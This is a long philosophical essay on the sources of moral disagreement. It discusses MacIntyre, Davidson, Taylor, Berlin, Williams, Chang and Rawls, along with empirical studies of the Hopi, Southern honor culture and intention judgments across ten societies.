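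Placher (1989), in *After Babel*, quotes some of Stout's examples of moral agreement. Everyone thinks that nuclear destruction would be bad, that the murderer Charles Manson is no model for the young, and that torturing innocent people for fun is abhorrent. Most people would also rather give legal protection to neighbours of another religion than restart the wars of religion. This last example is the most impressive, because Europeans once killed each other over religious differences, while the others only exclude positions that hardly anyone holds.

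Quirk accepts most of what Stout takes from Davidson but thinks the resulting agreement is too thin to settle much. Everyone agrees that slavery is wrong, but they may disagree about what counts as slavery or whether a particular arrangement is a case of it. In another of his examples, someone condemns a terrorist attack on the supporters of a tyranny by saying that one may not do evil to promote good. The attacker can accept that principle and reply that killing people who passively support tyranny isn't evil. Quirk thinks that people who want to settle such disputes need *middle-level principles*, which are specific enough to guide judgement about a kind of case, or else a shared skill in applying more general ones. One of his examples of a middle-level principle is that abortion after the first three months of pregnancy is always wrong unless there is a strong reason for it.

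Both sides of the abortion debate appeal to the shared judgement that slavery is wrong. Opponents of abortion compare the embryo to an enslaved person whom the law refused to recognise as a person. Defenders compare compulsory pregnancy to forced labour. Agreement about slavery can't settle which analogy is better.

Stout was more hopeful. He compared the disagreement over abortion with one among cosmologists about the origin of the universe. Nobody knows what will settle that dispute, but rational argument might. Alan Donagan, a Kantian philosopher who reviewed Stout's book in the London Review of Books, rejected the comparison. He argued that cosmologists agree about the relevant physics and lack observations, whereas both sides on abortion think they already have the right principles, and no new medical information would change their minds. He overstated this, since some people who would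 permit early abortions do care when a fetus begins to feel pain. But he was right about anyone who thinks that an embryo has a right to life from conception, or that a woman's right over her body outweighs any claim the fetus might have.

Quirk acknowledges that whether a society has enough middle-level agreement is an empirical question, and he calls his own evidence anecdotal. He cites polls from the 1980s in which many Americans supported Ronald Reagan for their own economic benefit even though they thought his opponent, Walter Mondale, had fairer policies. These polls seem to show weak convictions rather than a lack of common ground, because these voters agreed with Mondale's supporters about what was fair.

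### Two names for one city

MacIntyre answered Davidson several times. Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, begins with a 1985 paper in which MacIntyre professed "polite surprise" at the idea that Davidson's attack applied to him. Davidson had objected to the view that rival systems of concepts organise the same raw, uninterpreted experience. MacIntyre said his own talk of rival schemes did not require any uninterpreted experience.

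*More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes MacIntyre's example from Ireland in 1700. Irish speakers called a certain place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, and meant by it a place that had kept its identity since 546. English settlers called it Londonderry, a name for a seventeenth-century settlement, and using that name took for granted that the settlement was legitimate. Someone who spoke both languages could find the place on a map under either name but could not replace one name with the other without changing what the speaker was committed to. Chopra (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*, quotes MacIntyre on people who belong fully to two such communities until economic pressure makes them choose one, a choice that may be between two views of the cosmos as well as two languages.

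The philosopher John Haldane, though sympathetic to MacIntyre's Thomism, thought Davidson's argument still applied. We can translate foreign words if they concern recognisably the same things as ours, and if we can't match them with anything, we have no reason to think they mean anything. Haldane also pointed out that MacIntyre explained these supposedly untranslatable ideas at length in English. MacIntyre replied that each language has its own standards for a good translation, so a version that satisfies speakers of one language may not satisfy speakers of the other. Cooper doubts that this is enough, because the two sets of standards must have something in common, such as a demand for consistency, or we could not recognise both as standards.

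MacIntyre's reply works better for particular concepts than for whole languages. Martha Nussbaum, who reviewed one of his books in the New York Review of Books, pointed out that the ancient Greeks had no concept exactly like the Christian idea of the will. They explained action by various kinds of reasoning, perceiving and desiring. An English reader can understand this difference and see why a Greek translation of Augustine might lose something. Someone who has learned both ways of thinking from the inside, as MacIntyre recommended, can notice what a translation leaves out and explain it to people who know only one.

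Davidson and MacIntyre can therefore both be right. Davidson's argument rules out a total failure of translation, and MacIntyre's requires only a local failure at the point in dispute. "Fetus" and "unborn child" are a little like the two names for the Irish city, because a speaker's choice between them often reveals a view about abortion. But people on both sides know what both terms refer to, and most grew up hearing both, so they have less to learn about one another than the Irish and the settlers had.

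### Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

Placher remarks that people who reach the same moral conclusion often start from very different premises. He counts this among the limits of liberal agreement, but other writers have seen it as a strength.

The US Congress created a national commission on research with human subjects in 1974, after journalists exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The eleven commissioners included scientists, lawyers and ethicists with different religious and philosophical views. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen was a commissioner, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin was a consultant. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the two recalled that the commissioners usually agreed about what researchers should be allowed to do in particular kinds of case, such as experiments on children, but gave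 different and sometimes incompatible reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners' confidence came from a shared sense of what was at stake in each kind of case, not from shared principles. The commissioners compared difficult cases with clearer ones and asked which differences mattered, a method called *casuistry*, which the book defends.

Jonsen and Toulmin wanted casuistry to succeed, so their account is not neutral. The commissioners also met regularly for several years and, unlike most people who argue about morality, had to produce recommendations that a government could use. Even so, one commissioner, the law professor David Louisell, dissented from part of their 1975 report on fetal research because, when a woman was about to have an abortion, it allowed some experiments that could not benefit the fetus. The method worked less well when a case involved one of the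 disputes MacIntyre had in mind.

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told a similar story about human rights. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, asked thinkers from many countries about their philosophical basis, and Maritain wrote the introduction to the published replies. He recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

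The diplomats who wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked separately from UNESCO's philosophers, but they too left out reasons that would have divided them. They removed a phrase that described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and they did not mention God. In December 1948, forty-eight states voted for the Declaration, none voted against it and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which had objected to the right to change one's religion. Maritain later wrote that liberals and communists might draw up identical lists of rights and still apply them differently, because they would rank conflicting rights differently.

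The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such settlements *incompletely theorized agreements* in an article of that name (1995). People accept a result, and perhaps a modest principle that explains it, without agreeing on a deeper theory. For example, they may all want to protect endangered species, some because they believe in duties to nature, some because the species may prove useful and some for religious reasons. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have to decide cases together in limited time. He thought such agreements also show respect for the losers, because the court rules against them without rejecting their most basic beliefs. He also recognised the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, as they often do with "slavery is wrong".

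### When a new case arrives

People who agree for different reasons may disagree about a new case in which those reasons support different conclusions. Suppose scientists could exterminate a species of mosquito that spreads malaria. People who wanted to protect species because they might be useful will probably approve, but those who believe in duties to nature may not, even though the two groups have voted together on wolves and whales for years. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, made a related objection in *In Praise of Theory* (1997). He argued that a judge may be able to decide most cases without much theory, but can't know in advance which case will require a more general justification.

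One reply, following Sunstein's approach, is that people can wait to decide about the mosquito until scientists are ready to exterminate it, and then compare it with cases they have already settled, such as the eradication of smallpox. They may reach another limited agreement, or find that one of their reasons mattered less to them than they had thought. Quirk's example of the terrorist shows that they might have split even if they had shared principles.

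I expect this reply to be more convincing for a court or commission, which can meet again, than for someone who has to write rules in advance.

Someone writing rules can record what people agreed about wolves and whales, but an official who later has to apply the rules to mosquitoes will need to know why those people agreed. Anyone who collects verdicts for writing rules should therefore also collect the reasons, even if the reasons conflict.

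### Taylor on moving from one view to another

Agreeing on particular cases doesn't change people's reasons. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) that reasoning can change them, even between people who share no explicit first premise. He thought people despair of moral argument because they expect too much of it, wanting considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one side right. In a serious moral dispute, the other side usually rejects the considerations that would prove the case.

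Taylor preferred to argue from what an opponent already believes. Nazi apologists, for example, rarely denied that killing people is wrong. They claimed that the victims were not fully human, had committed terrible crimes or were a mortal danger to others. A critic can attack these excuses without first proving that murder is wrong.

Sometimes the belief that needs attention is one the opponent has never put into words. Taylor imagines Pete, who screams at his parents, treats his younger siblings arrogantly and constantly feels cheated. Pete comes to see that he had confusedly assumed that the family owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have defended that principle, and he gives it up once he recognises it. He is confident that his new view is better because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he needs no general theory of what families owe their children. Researchers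 have since based interviews about values on this idea.

However, Pete's confidence isn't proof. If his parents really had treated him unfairly, a persuasive social worker might have talked him into the same confession, and he might have felt the same relief. Someone would have to check whether he had held the belief and whether it was mistaken.

Taylor's discussion of punishment gives a fuller example. He recalls the opening of Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, which describes the torture and execution of a man in the middle of the eighteenth century. Few people today would take their children to watch. One could argue with a defender of that execution as follows:

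1. The defender already accepts that pain is bad. He thinks that something more important outweighs it here.
2. Asked what that is, he says that the crime damaged an order that runs through both the cosmos and human society, and that only a punishment as terrible as the crime can repair it.
3. The critic gives him reasons to doubt that there is such an order. Taylor finds them in the scientific revolution. People who saw nature as a meaningful order had expected practical knowledge of it to remain limited and haphazard, and they could not explain why mechanical science became so successful at predicting and controlling things.
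4. If the defender gives up the cosmic order, he loses his reason for the torture. The badness of pain, which he accepted all along, now has nothing to outweigh it.
5. The critic then considers the move in reverse. A modern opponent of torture would have to come to believe in the cosmic order, and correcting a mistake in her present view would not lead her there.

At the start, one of the two people ranked cosmic order above the avoidance of pain and the other did not. The argument changed the defender's ranking by removing a false belief that supported it. Taylor does not claim that people gave up such punishments only for this reason, and he accepts that some of the other causes may have been sinister. The argument shows only that the new view is better than the old one, not that it is the best possible view.

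### Where the method stops

The third step works only if there is a false belief to remove. Many modern supporters of the death penalty think the worst murderers deserve to die, but do not connect this with any cosmic order. If a critic asks why death is the fitting punishment, a supporter may answer that there is no more basic reason. The critic can still look for inconsistencies in how the supporter applies the idea of desert, but there may be none.

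People who change their minds in opposite directions can also give similar accounts of the change. A former supporter of the death penalty may say that reading about innocent prisoners made her face something she had been ignoring. A former opponent may say the same about a murder in his family. Each has noticed a consideration they had neglected, which Taylor counts as a way of reducing error, but they reach opposite verdicts. To choose between them, we would need to know how much weight each consideration deserves.

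Taylor thought that reason might be powerless between people from very different cultures, and he wrote that we barely understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs. Argument about equal rights can begin only when people can imagine their own society as one possibility among many. After that, people often defend inequality with excuses, such as the claim that women would deserve the same status as men if they were equally capable. People can refute that claim by giving women the same opportunities and seeing what happens. Taylor admitted that other excuses might have no rational answer.

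His essay opens with abortion as a dispute in which neither side can persuade the other, but never returns to it. The method could still help there by exposing the inconsistency of a politician who wants to ban abortion but would arrange one for his daughter, or of a campaigner who appeals to bodily freedom only on this subject. But a consistent opponent and a consistent defender of abortion would still disagree, and they would have no such mistakes to correct.

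## Value conflict without confusion or error

One explanation of disagreements in which neither side has made a mistake is that life contains more goods than anyone can fully serve, and that nothing obliges people to put those goods in the same order. Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas, defended this view under the name of *pluralism*, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams developed it. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

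1. There are several basic goods, and none of them is merely a form or an amount of another.
2. People cannot realise all of these goods together.
3. Reason does not require any single ranking of them.
4. So informed and clear-headed people can rank them differently.

The third premise is that more than one ranking remains after reason has ruled out the bad ones. A pluralist can still say that someone who puts his own amusement above other people's lives is mistaken.

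### One measure for all goods

In *Conflicts of values*, Williams (1981) credited Berlin with insisting that values are plural and do not reduce to one another. *Monists* deny this. As Chang explains, one value reduces to another if there is nothing more to having the first than having the second. If a painting's beauty were just the pleasure it gives, beauty would reduce to pleasure. Jeremy Bentham thought all values were quantities of pleasure, and John Stuart Mill thought they were quantities or qualities of happiness.

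Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave monists one of their best arguments. He observed that ordinary moral rules, such as keeping promises and helping people in need, sometimes conflict, and that people choosing between them often ask which choice would do more for human happiness. If people consult happiness when their other values conflict, perhaps those values were about happiness all along. In that case, if two legislators agreed on how a law would affect everyone's happiness but disagreed about whether to pass it, one of them would be judging the law by the wrong measure.

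But people don't always appeal to happiness. Most would not want a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. A monist can reply that patients would live in fear if surgeons did this, but most people would still object if the surgeon could keep it secret. Sidgwick's observation shows that happiness is one of the things people weigh, which pluralists accept.

Monists also ask how anyone could choose rationally between goods that have no common unit. But ranking goods does not require one, and Chang adds that a rough unit may sometimes be available. She cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that we may be able to compare a poet with a historian, though less precisely than we can compare two poets.

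Monism might not eliminate conflict even if it were true. Michael Stocker argues that a single value can have aspects that do not reduce to each other, such as the sudden pleasure of good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. A monist could then feel torn between them and regret the one she gave up. This helps the monist explain why people feel torn, but it also weakens her claim that a single value would give everyone the same ranking. Chang reports that most philosophers find monism implausible, but she thinks the dispute depends on how to count values, a question on which philosophers have made little progress.

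### Goods that cannot be realised together

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 address, Berlin wrote that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together" and called this a conceptual truth. He thought the idea of a perfect society with every good in it was incoherent as well as unattainable. Governments, for example, have to restrict some people's liberty to feed the hungry, house the homeless and leave room for the liberty of others. Chang illustrates Berlin's view with two more cases. A wife who learns that her husband has been unfaithful gains knowledge but loses happiness, and justice may require punishing someone whom it would be merciful to forgive.

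Berlin's conceptual truth holds for some pairs of goods, while other conflicts last only as long as the circumstances that cause them. No judge in any society can both impose the full punishment and remit it. But the wife's knowledge makes her unhappy only because of what her husband did, and a richer state could house the homeless with less sacrifice of anyone's liberty.

Ronald Dworkin objected that many of these conflicts result from bad definitions. If liberty means being able to do whatever one likes, even a law against murder reduces it. Dworkin proposed that liberty is the freedom to do as one likes while respecting other people's moral rights. On this definition a law against murder reduces nobody's liberty, and neither does a tax on the rich if the money was never rightfully theirs. He argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that all our values support one another once we interpret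 them properly.

Williams had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2001. He thought that people who resent a law and complain that it has taken away some of their liberty need not be misusing the word. The law may be just, but they have still lost something. Dworkin's definition also depends on a prior view of what people have a right to. Two people who disagree about taxing the rich will usually disagree about those rights too, so they would have the same dispute in different words.

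### Whether reason supplies a ranking

Williams distinguished four claims, from weakest to strongest, about how far reason can settle conflicts of value. The first is that no single measure can settle every conflict. The second is that some conflicts cannot be settled by appealing to a further value, independent of the two in conflict. The third is that some conflicts cannot be rationally settled by appealing to any value, including the two in conflict. The fourth is that reason can never settle a conflict of values, and Williams did not think we had good reason to believe that. The pluralist argument needs only the third claim.

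His best-known evidence concerns regret. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the king has sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if he chose rightly, his obligation to her doesn't disappear once he has decided against it, and we would think him monstrous if he felt no regret. By contrast, when we discover that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, we drop it and don't miss it.

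In *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, Fives (2024) objects that this argument lacks a step. Williams treated a moral obligation as one reason among others, which other reasons can defeat, so he had to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. A driver who takes the faster road does not regret passing up the slower one, even if there were reasons to take it. One explanation is that Agamemnon has lost something that victory can't replace, but an irreplaceable good can still be less important than another. As Chang points out, some value can be lost whichever option we take, even if one option is better overall. Regret therefore supports the first two premises of the pluralist argument but not the third.

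Some philosophers think that reason can rank conflicting values. Strict deontologists hold that the duties not to lie, cheat or steal outweigh any benefit, while moderate ones make an exception when the benefit is large enough, such as preventing a nuclear war. But moderates have no agreed way to decide how large the benefit must be.

Followers of Aristotle offer a different objection, that a wise person can judge each case correctly without a general ranking. MacIntyre cites a lawsuit in which the Wampanoag tribe claimed land in Mashpee, Massachusetts. During the case, residents could hardly sell certain kinds of property, which was hard on retired people who had planned to move. John Rawls's principle of arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged didn't help, because nobody would know who the least advantaged were until the court decided. Nor did Robert Nozick's principle that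 people are entitled to what they have justly acquired, since the lawsuit was about who had justly acquired the land. The tribe proposed to exempt every property of an acre or less with a house on it. MacIntyre thinks this solution was just, although no rule produced it.

The proposal shows that people can reason about rival claims without first ranking them. But the town's selectmen refused it after seeming to agree, and one good compromise does not prove that every conflict has a uniquely correct answer. Pluralists can't prove that some conflicts lack one. The best evidence for their third premise is that philosophers have proposed many rankings and none has convinced all the informed people who have considered it. We would expect this if no ranking were required, but also if the correct one were very hard to find.

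### Antigone, Creon and Ismene

Deep conflict might still require fragmented premises. Sophocles' *Antigone* (about 441 BC) is a useful test of this because its characters share a religion, a city and a family. After Polynices dies attacking Thebes, its ruler, Creon, forbids anyone to bury him. Polynices' sister Antigone buries him anyway, and Creon condemns her.

Antigone and Creon worship the same gods, and both claim their support. Creon is Polynices' uncle, so the duty to bury one's relatives applies to him too, and Antigone belongs to the city that her brother attacked. *Moral Dilemmas in Greek Tragedies*, an article on *Antigone* and *Agamemnon*, emphasises how one-sided both characters are. Antigone is arguably obsessed with her duty to her dead brother and neglects her living sister, Ismene, while Creon will sacrifice one relative after another to uphold the law.

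Ismene is an even better test than Creon. She grew up in the same house as Antigone and accepts that the dead have a claim on her. She asks their forgiveness because she is going to obey Creon. The sisters recognise the same considerations, accept the same facts and reach opposite verdicts. Ismene is afraid of Creon, so their disagreement may not be purely about values, but nothing about it suggests that either sister lacks a premise the other has.

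MacIntyre agrees that the play shows a conflict of good with good. Aristotle thought the virtues never conflict in a good person or a good city, and that a tragic hero fails because of a flaw. MacIntyre argues that this view led Aristotle to misread Sophocles. Antigone and Creon do have flaws, but the goods they represent would conflict whatever their characters were like. MacIntyre adds that people sometimes learn what their ends are only through such conflicts.

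MacIntyre distinguishes Sophocles's view from Berlin's pluralism. Plato, Aristotle and Aquinas believed in a cosmic order in which every virtue has its place and all are in harmony. Berlin, and before him the German sociologist Max Weber, thought that no single order could reconcile all human goods, so people have to choose between them. MacIntyre objects that a judgement expressing only a choice is neither true nor false. He attributes to Sophocles a third view, that there is an objective moral order but human beings can't see how its demands fit together. Antigone has to recognise the authority of both claims, and choosing one does not release her from the other, so whatever she does, she will fail to do something she ought to have done.

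MacIntyre thinks that a person in a tragic situation still owes something to the claim she rejects, unlike a participant in modern moral debate, who chooses a principle and then owes nothing to the one he rejected. MacIntyre also thinks that she can act better or worse, for example generously or ungenerously, even if neither option is right. Judgements about how well she acts can be true or false.

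This contrast is unfair to Berlin, who denied that values were matters of taste, like preferring coffee to champagne. He wrote that choosing between great goods may bring an irreparable loss, which would make little sense if the good we gave up no longer had any claim on us. The real difference is that MacIntyre's Sophocles believes in a harmony that people can't perceive, while Berlin thought the idea of such a harmony incoherent, though Antigone's choice would feel the same to her in either case.

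Some readers deny that the play shows two goods in conflict, because the prophet Tiresias tells Creon that the gods want the body buried, and Creon finally admits that he was wrong. MacIntyre could reply that a god's verdict ends the conflict without showing how the two claims fit together. A defender of the fragmentation thesis might instead say that Antigone's loyalty to kin came from an older, heroic society and Creon's concern for law from the later city. That may be so, but the conflict doesn't depend on where the values came from, because any people who care about both their brothers and their city will face it when a brother attacks the city.

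### Rawls's burdens of judgment

Rawls, an American political philosopher, wanted to explain how disagreement could arise among people who reason in good faith. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed six causes, which he called the *burdens of judgment*. He left out prejudice, self-interest and stubbornness, which obviously cause disagreement too. Suppose a parliament is debating whether doctors may help dying patients to end their lives:

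1. *The evidence is complex and conflicting.* Members may interpret the experience of other countries differently when they ask whether relatives put pressure on patients. This is a disagreement about facts.
2. *People give different weight to considerations that they agree are relevant.* Two members may both care about a patient's freedom and the protection of vulnerable people, but put them in a different order. This is value conflict.
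3. *Concepts are vague.* Members may agree to help patients whose suffering is "unbearable" and disagree about whether a particular patient's is. This is a difficulty about how to apply a word.
4. *People's experiences differ.* A nurse who has watched patients die in pain may judge both the evidence and the values differently from a man whose brother felt pressed to die. Experience is a cause of disagreement, and it can produce either a factual dispute or a value conflict.
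5. *There are different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, and an overall assessment is difficult.* A doctor's duty not to kill and a patient's relief from pain are hard to compare. This may be value conflict, but it could also conceal fragmented premises, if members have no standard for comparing the two.
6. *No set of institutions can make room for every value.* The parliament has to choose, and any law it passes will leave out something worth having. This is Berlin's point about goods that can't be realised together, and it explains why societies have to set priorities at all.

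Rawls thought that the first four also cause disagreement outside morality, for instance in science. So the fact that the parties are reasonable isn't enough to show that their dispute is a value conflict, because they may have read different studies.

Rawls also believed that citizens could accept the burdens of judgment without doubting their own views. The British political philosopher Brian Barry objected that people who concede that others can reasonably reject their view of the good life can't remain certain of it. His objection is strongest for the first burden, since someone who learns that equally careful people read the evidence differently has a reason to be less confident. It is weaker for the second, because a person can know exactly how her opponent ranks two goods and still prefer her own ranking. She only has to give up the belief that every reasonable person would share it.

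### Options on a par

Rawls's fifth burden raises the question of whether an overall assessment is always possible. Take again the legislature that can pay for either counselling for victims' families or a review of old convictions. Suppose each would cost a million dollars. Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to show that two such options may be neither better, worse nor equal:

1. After careful thought, counselling does not seem better than the review.
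2. The review does not seem better than counselling.
3. Counselling with an extra $100 is slightly better than counselling without it.
4. Counselling with the extra $100 still does not seem better than the review.
5. If counselling and the review were equally good, anything better than counselling would be better than the review.
6. By steps 3 and 5, counselling with the extra $100 would then be better than the review, which contradicts step 4.
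7. So counselling and the review are not equally good, and by steps 1 and 2 neither is better.

Philosophers explain this result in different ways. Some think one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. In that case at least one of steps 1, 2 and 4 is false, although all three seem true. Others think it is indeterminate which is better, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Others think the options are *incomparable*, and many of them believe that no reason could then justify choosing one over the other.

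Chang defends *parity*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She thinks we overlook it because we assume that values behave like numbers. Her argument for parity starts with an option that is clearly worse than the review, such as a counselling service that reached one family and upset them. If we improve this service by small steps until it is the one the legislature had in mind, it seems that no single step could turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. She concludes that the two programmes are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal. The philosopher Luke Elson has objected that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle about the heap, in which adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains of sand into a heap. If a series of steps that each look harmless misleads us in that puzzle, it may also mislead us here.

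Chang also holds that options can be compared only in a given respect. The two programmes may be on a par as ways of serving justice, while one is clearly better at relieving distress.

If parity exists, informed people can reasonably make different choices. One legislator can vote for counselling and another for the review without either making a mistake. But if the programmes are on a par, neither is better, so both legislators would be wrong to claim that their own is. Parity therefore supports the pluralist conclusion about people's choices more than the one about their rankings.

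Parity also matters for surveys that force people to choose one of two options. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 respondents think counselling is better, 200 prefer the review, and 500 consider them on a par and pick at random. Counselling will win by about 550 to 450, and the public will look closely divided even though half the respondents think neither option is better. Adding the answer "neither is better" would identify those 500, but it would not show whether they think the options are on a par or exactly equal. The pollster could then add the $100 to counselling and ask the original question again. If the 500 think the options are exactly equal, they should all now choose counselling, which would win by 800 to 200. If they think the options are on a par, the result should hardly change. Some respondents who think the options are equal might ignore such a small sum, so the test could only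 suggest which explanation is more likely.

### Seeing the force of the other ranking

The American philosopher David Wong described *moral ambivalence* in *Natural Moralities* (2006). People feel it when they understand why reasonable and knowledgeable people resolve a conflict of values differently, and become less sure that their own judgement is uniquely right. They may still keep their own ranking of the values. One conflict that interested Wong is between a morality centred on relationships and community and one centred on individual rights.

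Imagine a woman from a Confucian family in California who turns down a job abroad to look after her ageing father. She thinks she chose rightly. But she can see why a friend left his parents to pursue a career, and she no longer thinks he must have been selfish or thoughtless.

Not every difference between ways of life produces this feeling. Alldritt (2023), in *Fundamental Disagreement and Ethical Self-Consciousness*, reads Williams as placing such differences on a spectrum, according to what people could in good faith regard as a livable life. The woman could live as her friend does. She might admire a medieval samurai's sense of honour, but she would hardly feel ambivalent about not sharing it.

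Wong concluded that there is more than one true morality, but not that every morality is true, since a morality has to help people cooperate and suit human nature. A defender of a single true morality can explain ambivalence as uncertainty, since a chess player may see the attraction of two moves without supposing that both are best. Wong's defenders can answer that chess players know that the better move is the one that wins, whereas the woman and her friend may disagree about what a good life is for. Ambivalence alone isn't enough to decide which explanation is right.

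The woman's case fits the definition of value conflict, because she recognises the considerations on both sides. But it could also be a sign of fragmented premises within one person. MacIntyre seems to have experienced such fragmentation. Menchaca-Bagnulo (2020), in *Desire, Conflict, and Tradition in Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, traces his interest in incommensurability to his youth, which he spent partly in a Gaelic oral culture of loyalty and fixed roles and partly in a middle-class culture of competition and worldly success. His studies then made it harder for him to think within any one coherent tradition.

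Further questions could help distinguish the two. Suppose the woman says that she would have gone abroad if her sister had lived nearby, but not if her father had been dying, and that she would never let him choose her husband. If she can explain how these answers fit together, she has some way of weighing family duty against her own freedom, even though she learned about them from different traditions. If instead she thinks only of duty when she talks to her father and only of rights when she talks to her friend, and has no idea how to weigh one against the other, she is closer to the condition MacIntyre described. She could also be in both conditions, with a settled ranking for decisions about work and none for decisions about marriage.

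## Evidence on where moral disagreements come from

One can learn how the woman in California weighs duty against freedom by asking what she would have done if the facts had been different. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen turned such questions into a general test in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He called a value judgement *basic* for a person if no change in their factual beliefs would lead them to revise it, and *non-basic* if some change would. Suppose a minister says that a country is better off whenever its national income rises. If he is asked whether this holds even when the poor become poorer and says no, his judgement was non-basic.

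### What the test can prove

One answer like the minister's proves that a judgement is non-basic, but no number of answers can prove that a judgement is basic, because nobody can go through every conceivable set of facts. A pacifist who says she would never kill anyone may stick to it when she imagines an invasion, a burglar and a runaway train, but she might still give way at the next example. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that economics can help people who disagree about means but not people who disagree about ends. Sen replied that we can never be sure a disagreement is about basic judgements, so factual argument may always turn out to be useful.

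However, people can disagree about non-basic judgements without disagreeing about facts. For example, one voter might accept the death penalty if each execution prevented at least one murder, while another might accept it only if each execution prevented a hundred. Both judgements are non-basic, because some facts would change either voter's mind. But if both voters believed research showing that each execution prevented five murders, they could still vote on opposite sides. This is a value conflict, because they give different weights to the same considerations.

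A moral disagreement may be radical, meaning that it might persist even after ignorance, bias and bad reasoning were corrected. Philosophers who reject objective moral truth often claim that many moral disagreements are radical, whereas scientific ones tend to disappear as the evidence improves. Moral realists reply that factual error, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination or too little systematic reflection could explain most moral disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not settled which factors belong on this list. For example, some think that emotion distorts moral judgement, while others think that it can help. Until they agree, it may be premature to estimate with confidence how much moral disagreement is radical.

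Nobody can observe perfectly informed and rational people, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers find groups that disagree and try to rule out ignorance, bias and bad reasoning as explanations. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that we have no way of knowing what perfectly informed and rational people would believe, so we should ask what happens to real people in reasonably good conditions.

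### The Hopi and their birds

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, looked for a basic moral disagreement between white Americans and the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. One Hopi man told him that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why white Americans were more likely to object, such as a Hopi belief that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for it, but found none. He concluded that the two groups probably had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals.

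The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams disputed this in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). Brandt needed to know that the Hopi and white Americans understood the children's game in the same way. Moody-Adams doubted that an outsider could establish this, since he may always have missed some belief that gives an action a different meaning. This is Sen's difficulty again, because Brandt could have found a factual belief that explained the difference but could not prove that there was none.

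Moody-Adams also denied that a culture is a clearly bounded unit with a single moral code that a visitor could compare with another culture's. Smyth replies that the argument about radical disagreement only requires people who disagree, whatever their culture. He is right, but his reply doesn't help Brandt with the first objection. Brandt's contrast may also have been less sharp than it looked, because many white Americans shot birds for sport.

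### Honour in the American South

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett tried to explain why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the South of the United States than in the North. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities in places such as Scotland, where thieves were less likely to take a man's cattle if they expected him to retaliate violently. Cohen and Nisbett thought these settlers' descendants had kept a code of honour that permits a harsh response even to a small insult.

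They tested this in several ways. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, an assistant bumped into white male students in a corridor and called them a rude name. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in southerners who were insulted and 42% in southerners who weren't. Among northerners the figures were 33% and 39%, so the insult seemed to make little difference. In another experiment, Cohen and Nisbett wrote to employers across the country as an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to come outside. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than employers in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, the replies differed little by region.

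The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argued that this was a plausible case of radical disagreement. A northerner and a southerner can agree about what the man said and who threw the first punch, and neither seems to be judging out of prejudice or self-interest.

Simon Fitzpatrick replied in 2014 that people absorb the norms of their group without noticing and rarely reflect on them. The southerners and northerners might therefore agree if they compared their intuitions about insults with their other beliefs and tried to make them all consistent. Smyth objects that northerners absorbed their views in the same way, as did nearly everyone who now believes that slavery is wrong. If a lack of reflection discredits the southerners' view of honour, it discredits these views too. Fitzpatrick may still be right that such reflection could lead to agreement, but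 nobody has tested this with these employers.

The two groups may also differ about facts. A southerner may believe that a man who ignores an insult will soon have to put up with something worse, which was probably true in herding country. The cortisol results are weak evidence of moral disagreement because a man can be furious and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The employers' letters are better evidence because they come closer to moral judgments.

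### Intentions in ten societies

In a 2016 study, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tried to reduce factual disagreement by writing the facts into short stories, which they read to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. The stories were about theft, violence, poisoning and breaking a food taboo. In one version of the theft story, a man takes someone else's bag on purpose, and in another he mistakes it for his own.

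People in all ten societies took intentions and excuses into account to some degree, but how much these mattered, and for which offences, varied widely between societies. In Los Angeles, people judged the deliberate theft much more severely than the mistake. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, whether someone had acted on purpose made very little difference.

A later experiment helps explain the result from Yasawa, where people generally avoid speculating about what is in someone else's mind. Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawans, unlike North Americans, judged harmful accidents more severely than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers led some Yasawans to think about people's thoughts, those participants judged the failed attempts more severely. They evidently already had the idea that intentions matter, and gave it more weight once their attention was drawn to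 it.

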